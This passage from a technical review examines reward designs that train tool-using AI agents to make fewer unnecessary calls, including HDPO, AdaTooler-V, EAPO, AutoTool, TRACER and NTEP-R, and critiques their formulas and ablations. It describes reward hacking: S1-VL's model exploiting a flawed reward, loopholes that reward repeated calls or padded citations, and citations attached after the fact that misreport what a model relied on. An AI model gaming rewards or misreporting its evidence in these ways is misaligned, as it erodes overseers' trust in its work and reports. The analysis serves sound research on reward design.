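At the best weight, 0.15, HDPO beats standard GRPO on all five benchmarks, by 2.4 points on average. This is good evidence that an agent can make fewer calls without losing accuracy. Raising the weight to 0.20 loses 1.9 of those points, so the weight still needs tuning. The gain on V\* is also 2.4 points, but that benchmark has only 191 questions, so the gain amounts to four or five more correct answers. If the researchers picked 0.15 because it did best on these tests, the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

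The ablation also omits the most important comparison for the argument, a run with a combined reward, so it doesn't show that separating the two goals works better than adding them with a well-chosen α. A fair test would train the same starting model on the same questions with several values of α and plot accuracy against calls for both methods.

Metis improved most on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, where it scored 65.2% and the base model scored 38.8%. Yan and colleagues credit HDPO for this gain, but they give no WeMath result for standard GRPO, so the training data or reinforcement learning in general could explain it. On the other four mathematics and logic benchmarks, the average gain over the base model was 2.8 points.

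The paper's best-known figure, the fall from 98% to 2%, compares the model trained with standard GRPO to the one trained with HDPO. It is an example, not an average over all benchmarks. The paper calls it a reduction in tool invocations in one place and a reduction in redundant ones in another. But it describes no method for judging whether a single call was redundant, so the figure is best read as the share of questions on which the agent used a tool.

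*Beacon* reports a much higher rate, roughly 30% on both easy and hard questions. Different benchmarks and prompts could explain the gap. Metis's system prompt includes instructions to minimize unnecessary tool use and not to call tools to confirm known information, but the *Beacon* tests used an edited version of that prompt. Even so, an agent that called tools mainly when needed should show a larger difference between easy and hard questions.

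### AdaTooler-V: a charge that depends on the question

A uniform penalty on tool calls does not account for whether tools help with a given question. In *AdaTooler-V*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) estimate whether tools help with each question before training and set the reward accordingly. Their agent answers questions about images and videos with tools that crop images, extract video frames or clips, and draw paths on images.

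A large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, first answers each training question eight times with tools and eight times without. The difference in accuracy is the question's Tool Benefit Score:

ΔS = accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools

The agent in training is a 7B model. An attempt with n calls, out of a maximum of N, receives

R = base reward + 0.6 × ΔS × exp(−2((n − N)/N)²)

The base reward covers correctness and format. The exponential rises from 0.14 with no calls to 0.61 at half the maximum number of calls and 1 at the maximum. Each extra call therefore lowers the reward if tools hurt (ΔS is negative) and raises it if they help. The 2025 preprint of *AdaTooler-V* states the second effect explicitly.

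Here are the rewards for the three correct café attempts, with a maximum of ten calls and a base reward of 1:

| Attempt | Calls | ΔS = −0.75 | ΔS = 0 | ΔS = +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.17 |
| B | 5 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.27 |
| C | 9 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.44 |

The reward works as intended in the left column. The right column is the realistic one, because the agent can't read the café's sign without a tool, and there the attempt with the most unnecessary calls gets the highest reward. An agent could increase its reward by reading the sign repeatedly. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong attempt with nine calls would get 0.44 from the tool term alone.

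The middle column also matters, because ΔS is zero and calls aren't penalised when the large model always answers a question correctly both with and without tools. Calls are most clearly unnecessary on these "right both ways" questions, which were the largest group for both DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. The score identifies questions where tools change accuracy, which aren't necessarily the questions where tools are needed.

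The estimate is noisy too. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly with or without tools, the difference in accuracy between eight attempts with tools and eight without has a standard deviation of 0.25, so chance alone will often produce a sizeable bonus or penalty. The estimate also depends on the model, because a 72B model may be able to read a sign that a 7B model has to enlarge.

Despite these problems, the new reward raised average accuracy on four benchmarks to 69.9%, compared with 67.6% for standard GRPO after the same supervised fine-tuning. The largest gain was on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in videos, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.7%. Changing the weight of the tool term from 0.6 to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 lowered the average to between 68.5% and 69.1%.

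The evidence for efficiency is weaker. Responses became much shorter early in training, which Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute to fewer unnecessary calls on simple questions. But shorter responses could also mean less reasoning between calls. Anyone reusing this reward should therefore record the number of calls, separately for questions with negative, zero and positive scores.

### EAPO: testing the agent without tools during training

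Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, get their estimate from the model in training. Their method, EAPO, makes 16 attempts at each question and bans tools in at least two of them. These attempts show whether the model can answer by itself, which it might otherwise never try. If c is the number of calls in an attempt, c_min the fewest in any correct attempt and d the share of attempts that were wrong, the reward becomes

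R × [d + (1 − d) × exp(−(c − c_min))]

A correct attempt that makes one more tool call than the minimum keeps 43% of its reward if nine in ten attempts at the question were correct, but 94% if only one in ten was. The penalty is therefore small while the agent still gets most attempts at a question wrong.

The tests covered text-only mathematics and factual questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO scored 51.6 on factual questions against 46.8 for standard GRPO, measured by F1 (word overlap with the reference answer), and made 2.08 calls per question instead of 2.87. On mathematics, it was more accurate (63.5% against 60.2%) but made slightly more calls (0.99 against 0.96). When the researchers removed the penalty on calls, calls on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and accuracy fell, while calls on the MATH benchmark barely changed.

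Results on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K show the limits of this approach. The untrained 7B model solved 90.2% of them without tools. After EAPO training, the agent solved 92.0% and had learned to avoid calls beyond the first, but it still averaged 1.01 calls per problem.

### AutoTool: choosing a mode before answering

In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AutoTool, an agent that begins each answer with a marker that switches its zoom tool on or off. A correct answer earns a tool reward of 1 in either mode. A wrong answer earns −0.5 if the agent used the tool and 0 if it didn't.

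The base model prefers to answer without tools, so for the first 60 of 80 training steps AutoTool multiplies the tool reward by a factor that favours the less common mode:

with tools: 1.2 + 0.5 − F

without tools: 1.2 − 0.5 + F

F is the share of attempts in tool mode. If F reaches 80%, this term gives a correct answer 0.9 with tools and 1.5 without them. For the last 20 steps, both factors are 1.2, and the agent chooses freely whether to use tools.

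When the modes were not balanced, the tool-free mode dominated early and accuracy on V\* was 84.3%, compared with 90.1% for the full method. Extreme weights also failed. When Ma, Zhao and colleagues set the starting factor to 0 instead of 1.2, the agent often chose tool mode and then answered without calling the tool, which carried no penalty. At 5.0, it stopped choosing tool mode entirely.

AutoTool was also faster than DeepEyes, which used the zoom tool on every question. It took 25–29% less time on V\* and 36–45% less on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture. AutoTool used tool mode more often on high-resolution images than on POPE's smaller ones, so it adapted its tool use to the task.

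The final reward, however, penalises wrong answers after a call, not unnecessary calls. Those wrong answers are most common on hard questions, so the penalty discourages tool use most where the agent is least likely to answer correctly alone. If a correct answer is worth 1 before the tool reward, an agent with a 90% chance of answering correctly alone gains from using the tool if it raises that chance by just over 2 percentage points. An agent with a 20% chance needs a rise of about 17 points.

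### Two scientific agents: S1-VL and ToolSciVer

Two agents for scientific images show how much depends on the details. ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, describes a 32B model that writes Python code to crop, enlarge or annotate pictures. During training, the developers found that the model was exploiting a badly designed reward formula, a problem known as reward hacking, and they had to revise it. For responses in a valid format, the revised reward is

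R = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.1 × bonus

Consistency measures whether the reasoning supports the answer and whether the last crop shows what the question asks about. Efficiency is 0 for no calls, 1 for a single call, and falls back to 0 at eight calls. The bonus is 1 if the agent made any call. ScienceOne AI added it so that the agent wouldn't stop using tools entirely.

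The revision guards against collapse by rewarding calls the agent may not need. With equal consistency, a correct answer with one call earns 0.2 more than a correct answer with none, even if the picture was perfectly clear. A correct answer with eight calls still earns 0.1 more than one with none. The reward discourages repeated calls, but it also trains the agent to always make one call.

According to the accompanying text, a wrong answer scores zero, but the printed formula omits this condition. Anyone copying the formula should add it, because otherwise a wrong answer with one call could earn up to 0.5, as much as the full weight on correctness.

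Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, had more success with a version of OTC. Their agent decides whether a table, chart or figure supports or refutes a scientific claim. It can extract a table row or column, convert a chart to text, or zoom in. The reward multiplies the score for a correct, well-formatted answer by OTC's efficiency term, with two changes. The minimum number of calls comes from the current group of attempts, so a lucky guess doesn't affect the rest of training. If no attempt in the group is correct, the reward doesn't penalise the number of calls. Malformed and failed calls receive separate small penalties.

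In their ablation, the number of calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and accuracy rose. The penalty is mild: if some attempt in the group succeeds without tools, a correct attempt keeps 90% of its answer reward with one call and 77% with two. This mildness may help because the agent chooses between only two answers, so an attempt can easily succeed by guessing. If two attempts in a group guess without looking closely, there is a 75% chance that at least one is right and sets the minimum number of calls to zero.

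### What a count leaves out

All these rewards depend on how many calls the agent made, and some also depend on whether tools helped with the question, but none measures what an individual call contributed. Suppose the agent answers the café question correctly in two attempts, using four calls each time. In both attempts, it crops the sign, reads it and searches for the founding year. In the first, it then reads the sign again, while in the second it runs another search because two websites gave different years. Every reward in this section would score the two attempts the same, although only the first contains a wasted call.

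GRPO makes this worse, because attempt C's advantage of −1.41 in the all-correct group applies to both its useful search and its repeated readings. Over many attempts, the agent may still learn which calls to keep, because useful calls appear more often in correct attempts with few calls. But this signal is indirect, and it is weakest for calls that are needed only occasionally, such as checking a doubtful result.

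A count also ignores how much time and computation each call takes. Cropping an image and running a long web search each count as one, and an agent could reduce its count by packing several operations into one piece of code. Penalising time or tokens instead would account for the resources used, but still wouldn't show which calls were useful.

To do that, the reward needs information about individual calls. The citation-efficiency reward, described in "Rewarding only the calls that the answer cites", uses the agent's citations. CARE-PO, described in "Choosing how thorough the agent should be", uses a judgement of which calls the agent could have left out.

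## Rewarding only the calls that the answer cites

Suppose that the answer in each of the four-call café attempts above cites the results that support it. The answer then cites two calls in the attempt with the repeated reading and three in the attempt with the extra search. TRACER (Yu et al., May 2026) gives a higher reward to the attempt with three cited calls.

During training, a checker tests the agent's provenance records. An answer with valid records gets a higher reward if it cites a larger share of the agent's tool calls.

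### The provenance record

Each record names a tool turn, gives the evidence from that turn's result and states how the evidence supports the sentence. There are three possible relations:

- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats what the result states, with little change.
- **Compression:** the sentence shortens a longer result without adding anything.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows from the evidence by combining, comparing or calculating.

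Here is how the café answer might look if the agent wrote it out in full (the café's name is invented too):

| Sentence | Tool turn | Evidence | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign reads "Café Flora". | OCR_1 | "Café Flora" | Quotation |
| Café Flora opened in 1987. | Search_1 | "Café Flora first opened its doors in the spring of 1987" | Compression |
| It was 32 years old when the photograph was taken. | Calculator_1 | "32" | Inference |

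A sentence can have more than one record. The reference answers that Yu and colleagues built average 2.4 sentences and about 2.6 records.

The three relations come from TROVE, a benchmark for tracing text to its sources. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a text-only project by an overlapping team, dropped TROVE's fourth label, "Other", because it was too vague to train on. GenProve also used GRPO to reward accurate records, scoring them against reference records prepared in advance. TRACER instead checks each record against the agent's trajectory, so its reinforcement learning needs a reference answer but no reference records.

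### Checking the records

The first check covers the format. The output must be valid, every sentence must have a number, and every sentence must have at least one record. Each record then has to pass three more checks:

1. The tool turn exists in the trajectory.
2. The evidence really appears in that turn's result.
3. The stated relation holds between the evidence and the sentence.

A program can do the first of these, and also the second when the result is text. The third needs judgement. Yu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge for evaluation, but they don't name the model that checked relations during training.

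The prompts printed in the paper number tool calls inconsistently and need to be fixed before reuse. The prompt for writing reference records numbers a call by its position in the whole trajectory, while the prompt for checking records counts calls to each tool separately. The second reading of the café sign would be OCR_3 in the first prompt and OCR_2 in the second. A mismatch like this would make a valid record fail the check, and the agent loses its entire reward if even one record fails.

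### The reward

The reward has three parts. R_vqa is an ordinary outcome reward, 1 or 0. R_trace is 1 if the format and every record pass all the checks, and 0 if anything fails. The third part is the citation-efficiency reward:

R_cite = cited tool turns / max(tool turns made, 1)

A turn counts as cited if it appears in at least one valid record. The "max" only prevents division by zero when the agent makes no calls. The total is

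R = R_vqa × R_trace × (1 + 0.5 × R_cite)

An answer therefore earns nothing if it is wrong or if even one of its records is faulty. A correct answer with valid records earns between 1 and 1.5, depending on the ratio, so it always earns more than a wrong one, however many calls the agent made.

The table applies this to the café trajectory, assuming that every answer passes the checks:

| Trajectory | Calls | Cited | R_cite | Total reward |
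|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Without the repeated reading | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Without the calculator | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Without either | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Dropping the repeated reading raises the reward, as it should, but dropping the calculator call lowers it, even though the agent didn't need that call either. So the best trajectory, which has three calls, gets a lower reward than the one that keeps the calculator.

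This follows from using a ratio. If the answer cites some of the calls, removing an uncited one raises R_cite. Removing a cited one lowers R_cite, unless the answer cites every call, when it stays at 1. The reward therefore discourages uncited calls, even those the agent needed.

The agent could even lose its whole reward by dropping the calculator call. The model read the year 2019 directly from the photograph, so that year appears in no tool result. Without the calculator's "32", the only evidence for the last sentence would be the search result, which contains 1987 but not 2019. A strict checker could therefore reject the inference.

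### Extra credit for the cited calls

GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. TRACER adds a bonus of 0.3, which Yu and colleagues call local credit, to the tokens of each tool call that the answer cites, provided that the answer is correct and all its records are valid. Each call gets the bonus once, however many sentences cite it.

The formula for the advantage doesn't specify how to average a bonus that only some tokens receive. The table below uses the average and standard deviation of the total rewards alone. It covers the café attempts from earlier sections and assumes that A cites two of its three calls, B three of its five and C three of its nine. The fourth attempt is wrong in the first group, while in the second it is correct and has the same calls and citations as A.

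| Attempt | Total reward | One wrong: cited calls | One wrong: other text | All correct: cited calls | All correct: other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | +1.07 | +0.60 | +4.41 | +0.63 |
| B | 1.30 | +1.02 | +0.55 | +3.99 | +0.21 |
| C | 1.17 | +0.81 | +0.34 | +2.31 | −1.47 |

"Other text" includes the uncited calls. When all four attempts are correct, training discourages attempt C's six uncited calls and encourages its three cited ones. A penalty on the number of calls can't separate cited calls from uncited ones.

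But when one attempt is wrong, training still encourages C's uncited calls, though less than the cited ones. The total reward is a single combined score, so dividing by the standard deviation changes its effect from group to group, as with the combined penalties in the previous section. The gap between A and C in "other text" is 0.26 in the first group and 2.10 in the second.

The division also magnifies the bonus. In the all-correct group, cited calls, including the café agent's calculator call, get advantages of about 2 to 4. GRPO's limit on update size restrains this effect, and including the bonuses in the average would reduce it. But the local credit is never negative, so it encourages any call that the agent can cite, even if the call is unnecessary.

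### How Yu and colleagues built TRACE-BENCH

The training and test questions come from *ToolVQA* (Yin, Lei and Liu, 2025), a set of 23,655 largely machine-generated questions about real images. For each image, ChatGPT-4o chose tools one after another, then wrote a question whose answer was the result of the last call. To save money, the researchers limited the first tool to image description or text recognition. People later rewrote or corrected the annotations for 2,550 test questions.

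ToolVQA's trajectories list the calls and their results, but not which result supports which part of the answer. Yu and colleagues added that information as follows:

1. A vision-language model received the question, the trajectory and the correct answer. It wrote an explanation, split it into sentences and attached records to each one. The evidence had to match the tool's output character for character.
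2. A filter removed examples with an inconsistent answer or a malformed record.
3. For each cited piece of evidence, a verifier removed or masked that evidence, left the rest of the trajectory in place and evaluated the answer and its records again. If nothing changed, the record failed.
4. A model judge checked that the remaining records named real turns, gave authentic evidence and stated a reasonable relation.

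Unlike the reward, Step 3 tests whether the answer needs the results it cites. If someone deleted the first reading of the café sign, the name would still be available from the second, so the record would fail. Deleting the founding year would change the answer, so that record would pass. Deleting the calculator's result might not change the answer, because the verifier could subtract the years itself.

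The test also has limitations. If two readings are identical, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a record for either would fail even though the agent needs one of them. The test doesn't check the crop, because no record cites it. And a verifier that can already produce the founding year could give the same answer without the search result. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the test as a cautious filter, not proof that a result was necessary.

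The process kept 14,183 examples: 10,470 for training, 1,163 for validation and the 2,550 official test questions. It kept every test question but only 55% of the other candidates. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and the test questions may not have gone through the same filters.

Every question in the source data has an answer that came from a tool, so the benchmark can't measure whether the agent would avoid calling tools on a question that doesn't need them. The agent also learns a fixed opening from the demonstrations, because almost every trajectory starts by describing the image or reading its text. The reference trajectories contain 12,594 image descriptions, or nearly nine for every ten examples.

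### Results after each stage of training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to use tools and write records, and reinforcement learning then ran for 200 steps with eight attempts per question. They also trained a baseline on tool trajectories without records.

In the table, "traceable" is the share of answers whose records all passed the judge's checks. Provenance F1 combines precision and recall against the reference records. The last two rows each show results with one part of the reward removed.

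| Training | Accuracy | Calls | Failed calls | Traceable | Provenance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.62% | 5,580 | 3,730 | – | – |
| Supervised, tools only | 70.94% | 4,949 | 590 | – | – |
| Supervised, with records | 73.56% | 4,034 | 654 | 77.53% | 70.70% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 78.23% | 3,486 | 573 | 93.61% | 90.52% |
| Full reward minus R_cite | 75.13% | 4,251 | 615 | 87.28% | 79.28% |
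| Full reward minus R_trace | 74.58% | 3,839 | 593 | 91.67% | 82.77% |

The paper's headline result is a drop from 4,949 tool calls to 3,486. Of the 1,463 calls saved, 915 (63%) disappeared when the agent trained on demonstrations that included records, before it received any reward. Writing records may teach a model to make only the calls it will need for its answer. The filtering may also have reduced calls, since it removed examples in which a cited result made no difference. The tool-only baseline had the same starting model and tool format, but the paper doesn't say whether it trained on the same filtered examples.

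Reinforcement learning removed the other 548 calls. That stage introduced an answer reward, the all-or-nothing check, R_cite and local credit at once, and it concentrated on questions where some attempts succeeded and others failed, so comparing the two stages can't show which change reduced the calls.

The ablation is more informative. The agent made 3,486 calls with R_cite and 4,251 without it, 217 more than before reinforcement learning, so the citation term accounts for the whole reduction in this stage. Accuracy was 3.1 points higher with the term, so discouraging uncited calls didn't make the answers worse overall. This is good evidence for the citation-efficiency reward, although it comes from one training run per setting.

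R_cite mostly reduced calls that returned a result, which fell from 3,636 to 2,913. Failed calls fell only from 615 to 573. The reward discourages failed calls too, because an agent can't use them to support its answer, but the agent may not be able to predict which calls will fail.

Removing R_cite reduced both traceability and provenance F1 more than removing R_trace did, even though Yu and colleagues describe R_cite as mainly improving efficiency and R_trace as mainly improving the quality of the records. One likely reason is that R_cite counts only valid citations, so it rewards accurate records even without the all-or-nothing check.

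Two useful comparisons are missing. No run removes the local credit, so its contribution is unknown. No run replaces R_cite with a simple penalty per call either, so the results show that the citation term beats having no efficiency reward, but not that it beats such a penalty.

### Older baselines and an uncertain number of questions

TRACER's accuracy is 23.8 points above that of Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored 54.43%, the highest of the three closed-source models with tools. The other two are ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three are much older than the leading models of late 2026, and none had trained on ToolVQA's questions. The tool-only baseline had, and it beat Gemini-2.5-Pro by 16.5 points. TRACER's lead of 7.3 points over that baseline is therefore the fairest measure of what the method adds.

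Some of the older scores also come from a different test. The accuracy and call totals for ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are identical to those Yin and colleagues published in 2025. Their agents had ten tools instead of seven, and they measured accuracy and call counts only on the 1,622 test questions with text answers. The other 928 questions require image answers.

The TRACER paper reports a test set of 2,550 questions. The final agent made about 1.4 calls per question if the paper's call totals cover the whole set, or about 2.1 if they cover only the 1,622 questions with text answers. The percentage reductions in calls between TRACER's training stages are the same either way, so they are safer to quote than the averages.

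### A correct answer without tools earns nothing

Every sentence needs a record, and every record must name an existing tool turn. If the agent makes no calls, it has nothing to cite, so R_trace and the total reward are both 0, even when the answer is correct.

Suppose the question were just which year is stamped on the café photograph. The model can read the stamp without tools, but answering that way would earn 0. Running text recognition and citing the result would earn 1.5. If a group of attempts contained both kinds, GRPO would train the agent to make the needless call. TRACER can therefore reduce the number of calls to one, but not to zero.

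Yu and colleagues don't address this problem. It matters much less on TRACE-BENCH than it would for an agent like DeepEyesV2, which could answer most of its questions without tools. TRACE-BENCH's questions were designed around tool results, and the untrained model answers only 23.52% of them correctly without tools.

One possible fix is to let the agent cite the original image, without counting it as a call, and to set R_cite to 1 when the agent makes no calls. A correct direct answer would then earn 1.5. But the checker would have to look at the image, or the agent could cite it for facts that aren't visible. Sentences that rest on general knowledge would still have no source to cite. It would be simpler to use TRACER's reward only on questions that the current model can't reliably answer without tools.

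### Useful calls that the answer doesn't cite

Because the café answer doesn't cite the crop, R_cite is only 2/3 even when the agent makes no unnecessary calls. In TAE-Bench, Liu and colleagues handle this case better by crediting an earlier call if a credited call used its output.

Preparatory calls are common in TRACE-BENCH. The tool that describes a region needs a box around that region as input, and the object-location tool supplies such boxes. The reference trajectories contain exactly 3,094 calls to each tool, which suggests the calls come in pairs. The answer will usually cite the description, not the box.

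The benchmark's totals also limit how high R_cite can go. It has 36,431 records for 40,491 calls, so even if every record cited a different call, at least 4,060 calls (10%) would remain uncited. If no record cited an object location, object-location calls would make up three quarters of that minimum.

Searches that rule something out can also go unrewarded. Suppose the café agent finds two cafés with the same name and looks up both to learn which one is in the photograph. The search about the wrong café helped, but the answer has little reason to mention it. The agent could recover the reward by explaining in the answer why it rejected that café, but some readers would find the explanation distracting, while others would want it.

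A cross-check doesn't lower the reward if it agrees with the first result and the answer cites both. If the answer doesn't cite it, the reward can fall substantially. An answer that cites both of its two calls earns 1.5, but adding a third, uncited call reduces that to 1.33. Leaving local credit aside, the extra check lowers the expected reward unless it raises the chance of a fully rewarded answer by at least one eighth, for example from 80% to 90%. A check that raised the chance from 90% to 95% would lower the expected reward.

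Yu and colleagues address this objection mostly through the design of the reward. Its fixed part, worth 1, protects correct answers that include some uncited calls. Accuracy rose when they included R_cite, which gives this design some support. But they treat uncited calls as redundant exploration throughout, and they don't report how the number of calls to each tool changed. Those counts would show whether the agent cut its calls to object location, for instance, more than its calls to other tools.

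A developer can reduce the problem by using TAE-Bench's rule. If the cited reading used the cropped image, the crop would also count as cited. The efficient café trajectory would then have an R_cite of 1. Searches that rule something out are harder to credit, because no later call has to use their results.

### Citing more instead of calling less

The agent can also raise R_cite by adding citations. In the original café trajectory, the sentence about the sign could cite both readings. The extra record would pass every check because the turn exists, the evidence is authentic and the quotation is accurate. R_cite would rise from 3/5 to 4/5 and the total reward from 1.30 to 1.40, which is more than the 1.375 the agent would earn by not repeating the reading. The second reading would also receive local credit.

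The agent can also add a sentence to its answer for the same purpose. If it had asked for a description of the awning, it could add "The café has a green awning" and cite that result. Because R_cite is the proportion of calls that the answer cites, citing 20 of 20 calls earns the same reward as citing 2 of 2.

The all-or-nothing check gives some protection against padding, since each additional record is another chance to fail. Citing the second reading multiplies a passing answer's reward by 1.40/1.30, so it raises the expected reward only if the new record has more than a 93% chance of passing. Before reinforcement learning, 77.53% of answers passed all the checks. At 2.56 records per answer, that corresponds to about 90.5% per record, if records pass or fail independently. After reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives about 97.5%. These rough estimates suggest that padding becomes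 more rewarding as the agent gets better at writing records.

Yu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against widespread padding. The removal test should have removed many redundant citations from the demonstrations, so the agent didn't start with a habit of padding. Precision against the reference records also rose from 68.42% to 89.24% during reinforcement learning, and many extra citations would have lowered it. However, the run was short, at 200 steps, and nothing in the reward prevents padding. In longer runs, it would be worth tracking the number of records and sentences per answer.

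Applying the removal test during training would address the problem more directly, but it would require a lot of computation. With eight attempts per question and about 2.6 records per answer, it would add roughly 20 evaluations per question at every step. The test would also reject both readings of the sign, for the reason given above.

Other projects have added checks on the citations themselves. Under the reward prompt in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a judge counts how many of the required facts the citations cover and grades the amount of redundant or irrelevant citation from 0 to 3. A similar grade in TRACER could remove the extra reward for citing the same reading twice.

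In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained text-only search agents with a different ratio. They split each question into a list of facts before training. The reward is the share of those facts that the cited pages support and that connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts. A sentence about an awning would add nothing to the reward, because the awning isn't on the list. The researchers also counted at most 20 cited pages, to stop agents from citing pages in bulk.

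When Zhang and colleagues removed the required connection to the answer, accuracy fell on all four of their benchmarks, by 2.4 to 6.3 points. They found that the agent had learned to satisfy isolated facts unrelated to its answer. TRACER has no equivalent protection, because it checks only whether the evidence supports the sentence that cites it.

But this reward doesn't reduce waste. The agent's tool calls fell at first and then kept rising during training, while an agent trained with ordinary outcome rewards made fewer and fewer. Some of the extra calls were useful, since the agent checked its answers more thoroughly and became more accurate. A fixed list of facts prevents padding, but the reward doesn't penalize the agent for using ten searches to establish a fact that needed one.

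### Citations that don't match what the model used

A record can pass every check even if the model got its information elsewhere. The café agent might remember the founding year from its training data, run the search anyway and cite the page that confirms it. The citation is correct and lets a reader verify the year. TRACER would reward the search in full, even though the agent would have given the same answer without it.

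Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a small edit can make a model cite a different passage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five text passages and asked it to cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, left the original source available, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

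The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a set of web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with answer rewards did about as badly. The study had enough data to detect a change of around seven points, so it rules out a large improvement from that training.

These rates may not carry over to TRACER, which trains the records directly and works with images as well as text. But the model that wrote TRACER's demonstrations already had the correct answer and the complete trajectory, and it attached the evidence afterwards. An agent that imitates such records could learn to find a plausible source for a conclusion it has already reached.

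Yu and colleagues claim only that their checks show the cited evidence supports the answer, which may be enough for a reader who wants to verify it. Whether the model used the evidence also matters for reducing unnecessary calls, because the model could have skipped a call that only confirmed what it already knew. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether altering the cited evidence changes the model's judgement. The section "Checking whether tool results are used, ignored or trusted too much" covers this method.

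## Crediting each call for the evidence it adds

An agent can also earn credit for what its calls contributed, whether or not the answer cites them. NTEP-R checks the agent's calls against a list of the evidence the question requires. TACO compares the model's answers before and after it uses tools, and TAR compares how probable the answer is with and without the tool results.

### NTEP-R: listing the necessary evidence in advance

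Long and colleagues proposed NTEP-R (necessary tool-evidence path reward) in September 2026. Each training question comes with a list of necessary items. An item consists of a goal, the expected tool and the information that the agent should extract. The café question would have two:

| Goal | Tool | Necessary information |
|---|---|---|
| Find the café's name | Text recognition | Café Flora |
| Find the founding year | Web search | 1987 |

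The lists come from the agent's own practice attempts but are never shown to it. A teacher model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, removed unneeded calls from successful attempts and filled in the missing steps of failed ones.

During reinforcement learning, a judge model decides whether each call, together with the reasoning before it, pursued an item on the list. It also decides whether the agent's next piece of reasoning stated the necessary information. These decisions give four counts for each attempt:

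| Count | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H_goal | Items that the agent pursued at least once |
| H_info | Items whose information the agent extracted |
| M_goal | Calls that matched no item (misses) |
| D_dup | Repeated calls for the same item (duplicates) |

If the list has N items, the score is

R = (1/N) × (0.7 H_info + 0.3 H_goal − 0.3 M_goal − 0.1 D_dup)

Training adds half of this score to the rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.

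The paper gives two conflicting rules for a call for an item the agent has already completed. The formula in the main text counts the call as a duplicate, with a penalty of 0.1. Appendix A.4 counts it as a miss, with a penalty of 0.3, and defines a duplicate as a repeated call for an item that is still unfinished. The example below uses the appendix rule because the paper's theoretical analysis describes it as the accounting used in training.

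| Call | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crop the sign | Miss, because the list names a different tool | −0.3 |
| 2. Read the name | Goal and information | +1.0 |
| 3. Read the name again | Miss, because the item is complete | −0.3 |
| 4. Search for the founding year | Goal and information | +1.0 |
| 5. Subtract the years | Miss | −0.3 |

The points add up to 1.1, and dividing by two items gives 0.55. The main-text rule would give 0.65. Without the repeated reading and the calculator call, the score would be 0.85 under either rule. NTEP-R therefore discourages both unnecessary calls, whereas the citation-efficiency reward favours the calculator call.

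The agent also loses 0.3 points for the crop, even though it needed it. A more lenient judge might accept the crop as a first attempt to find the name. Calls 1 and 2 would then earn a total of 0.9 points instead of 0.7. The problem is less serious with Long and colleagues' own tools, which crop images, search by image and search for text. Their agent has no separate text-recognition tool, so it would read the enlarged sign itself, and the crop would be on the list.

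NTEP-R can reward retries. If the first reading had returned a garbled name, the item would still be unfinished, so a second reading would incur a 0.1 penalty and earn 0.7 if it produced the right name. Long and colleagues calculate that a retry is worth making if its chance of success is above one in seven.

The score also gives the agent something to learn from when every attempt at a question is wrong, since some attempts will have found more evidence than others. The judge assesses calls one by one, but the reward combines the results into a single score, so by the paper's formula the repeated reading and the web search still get the same advantage. The score is also mixed with the answer reward before GRPO's division, so its influence varies from group to group, which is the problem HDPO avoids.

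### How well NTEP-R works

Long and colleagues compared their agent, NTEP-8B, with SenseNova-MARS-8B, another trained agent with the same three tools:

| Benchmarks | Accuracy: SenseNova-MARS | Accuracy: NTEP-8B | Calls: SenseNova-MARS | Calls: NTEP-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (four) | 58.12% | 60.55% | 2.54 | 1.89 |
| Visual (three) | 81.90% | 83.40% | 1.86 | 1.08 |

NTEP-8B is more accurate and makes fewer calls, but another team trained SenseNova-MARS, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The ablation tests the reward more directly, although its training pools are unequal:

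| Reward | Questions in pool | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NTEP-R | 7,774 | 69.69% | 1.55 |
| Answer and goals only | 7,774 | 55.49% | 5.36 |
| Answer only | 3,859 | 69.63% | 3.11 |

The model trained with full NTEP-R made half as many calls as the one trained with the answer-only reward, at the same accuracy. It was also trained on twice as many questions, which could explain some of the reduction. NTEP-8B was trained on a third pool, which had 4,855 questions.

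The first two rows share a pool and show the effect of giving an agent credit for pursuing the right evidence even if it doesn't extract it. In one example, the agent had to find when a game was released on the Nintendo Switch. Its first search returned the date, but it made eight more searches before answering. With the full reward, the agent searched once.

To see what kinds of waste remained, the researchers had a judge label every call in 300 tool-using attempts per model:

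| Label | NTEP-R without the duplicate penalty | Full NTEP-R | SenseNova-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and used | 60.2% | 78.8% | 69.0% |
| Redundant | 13.5% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
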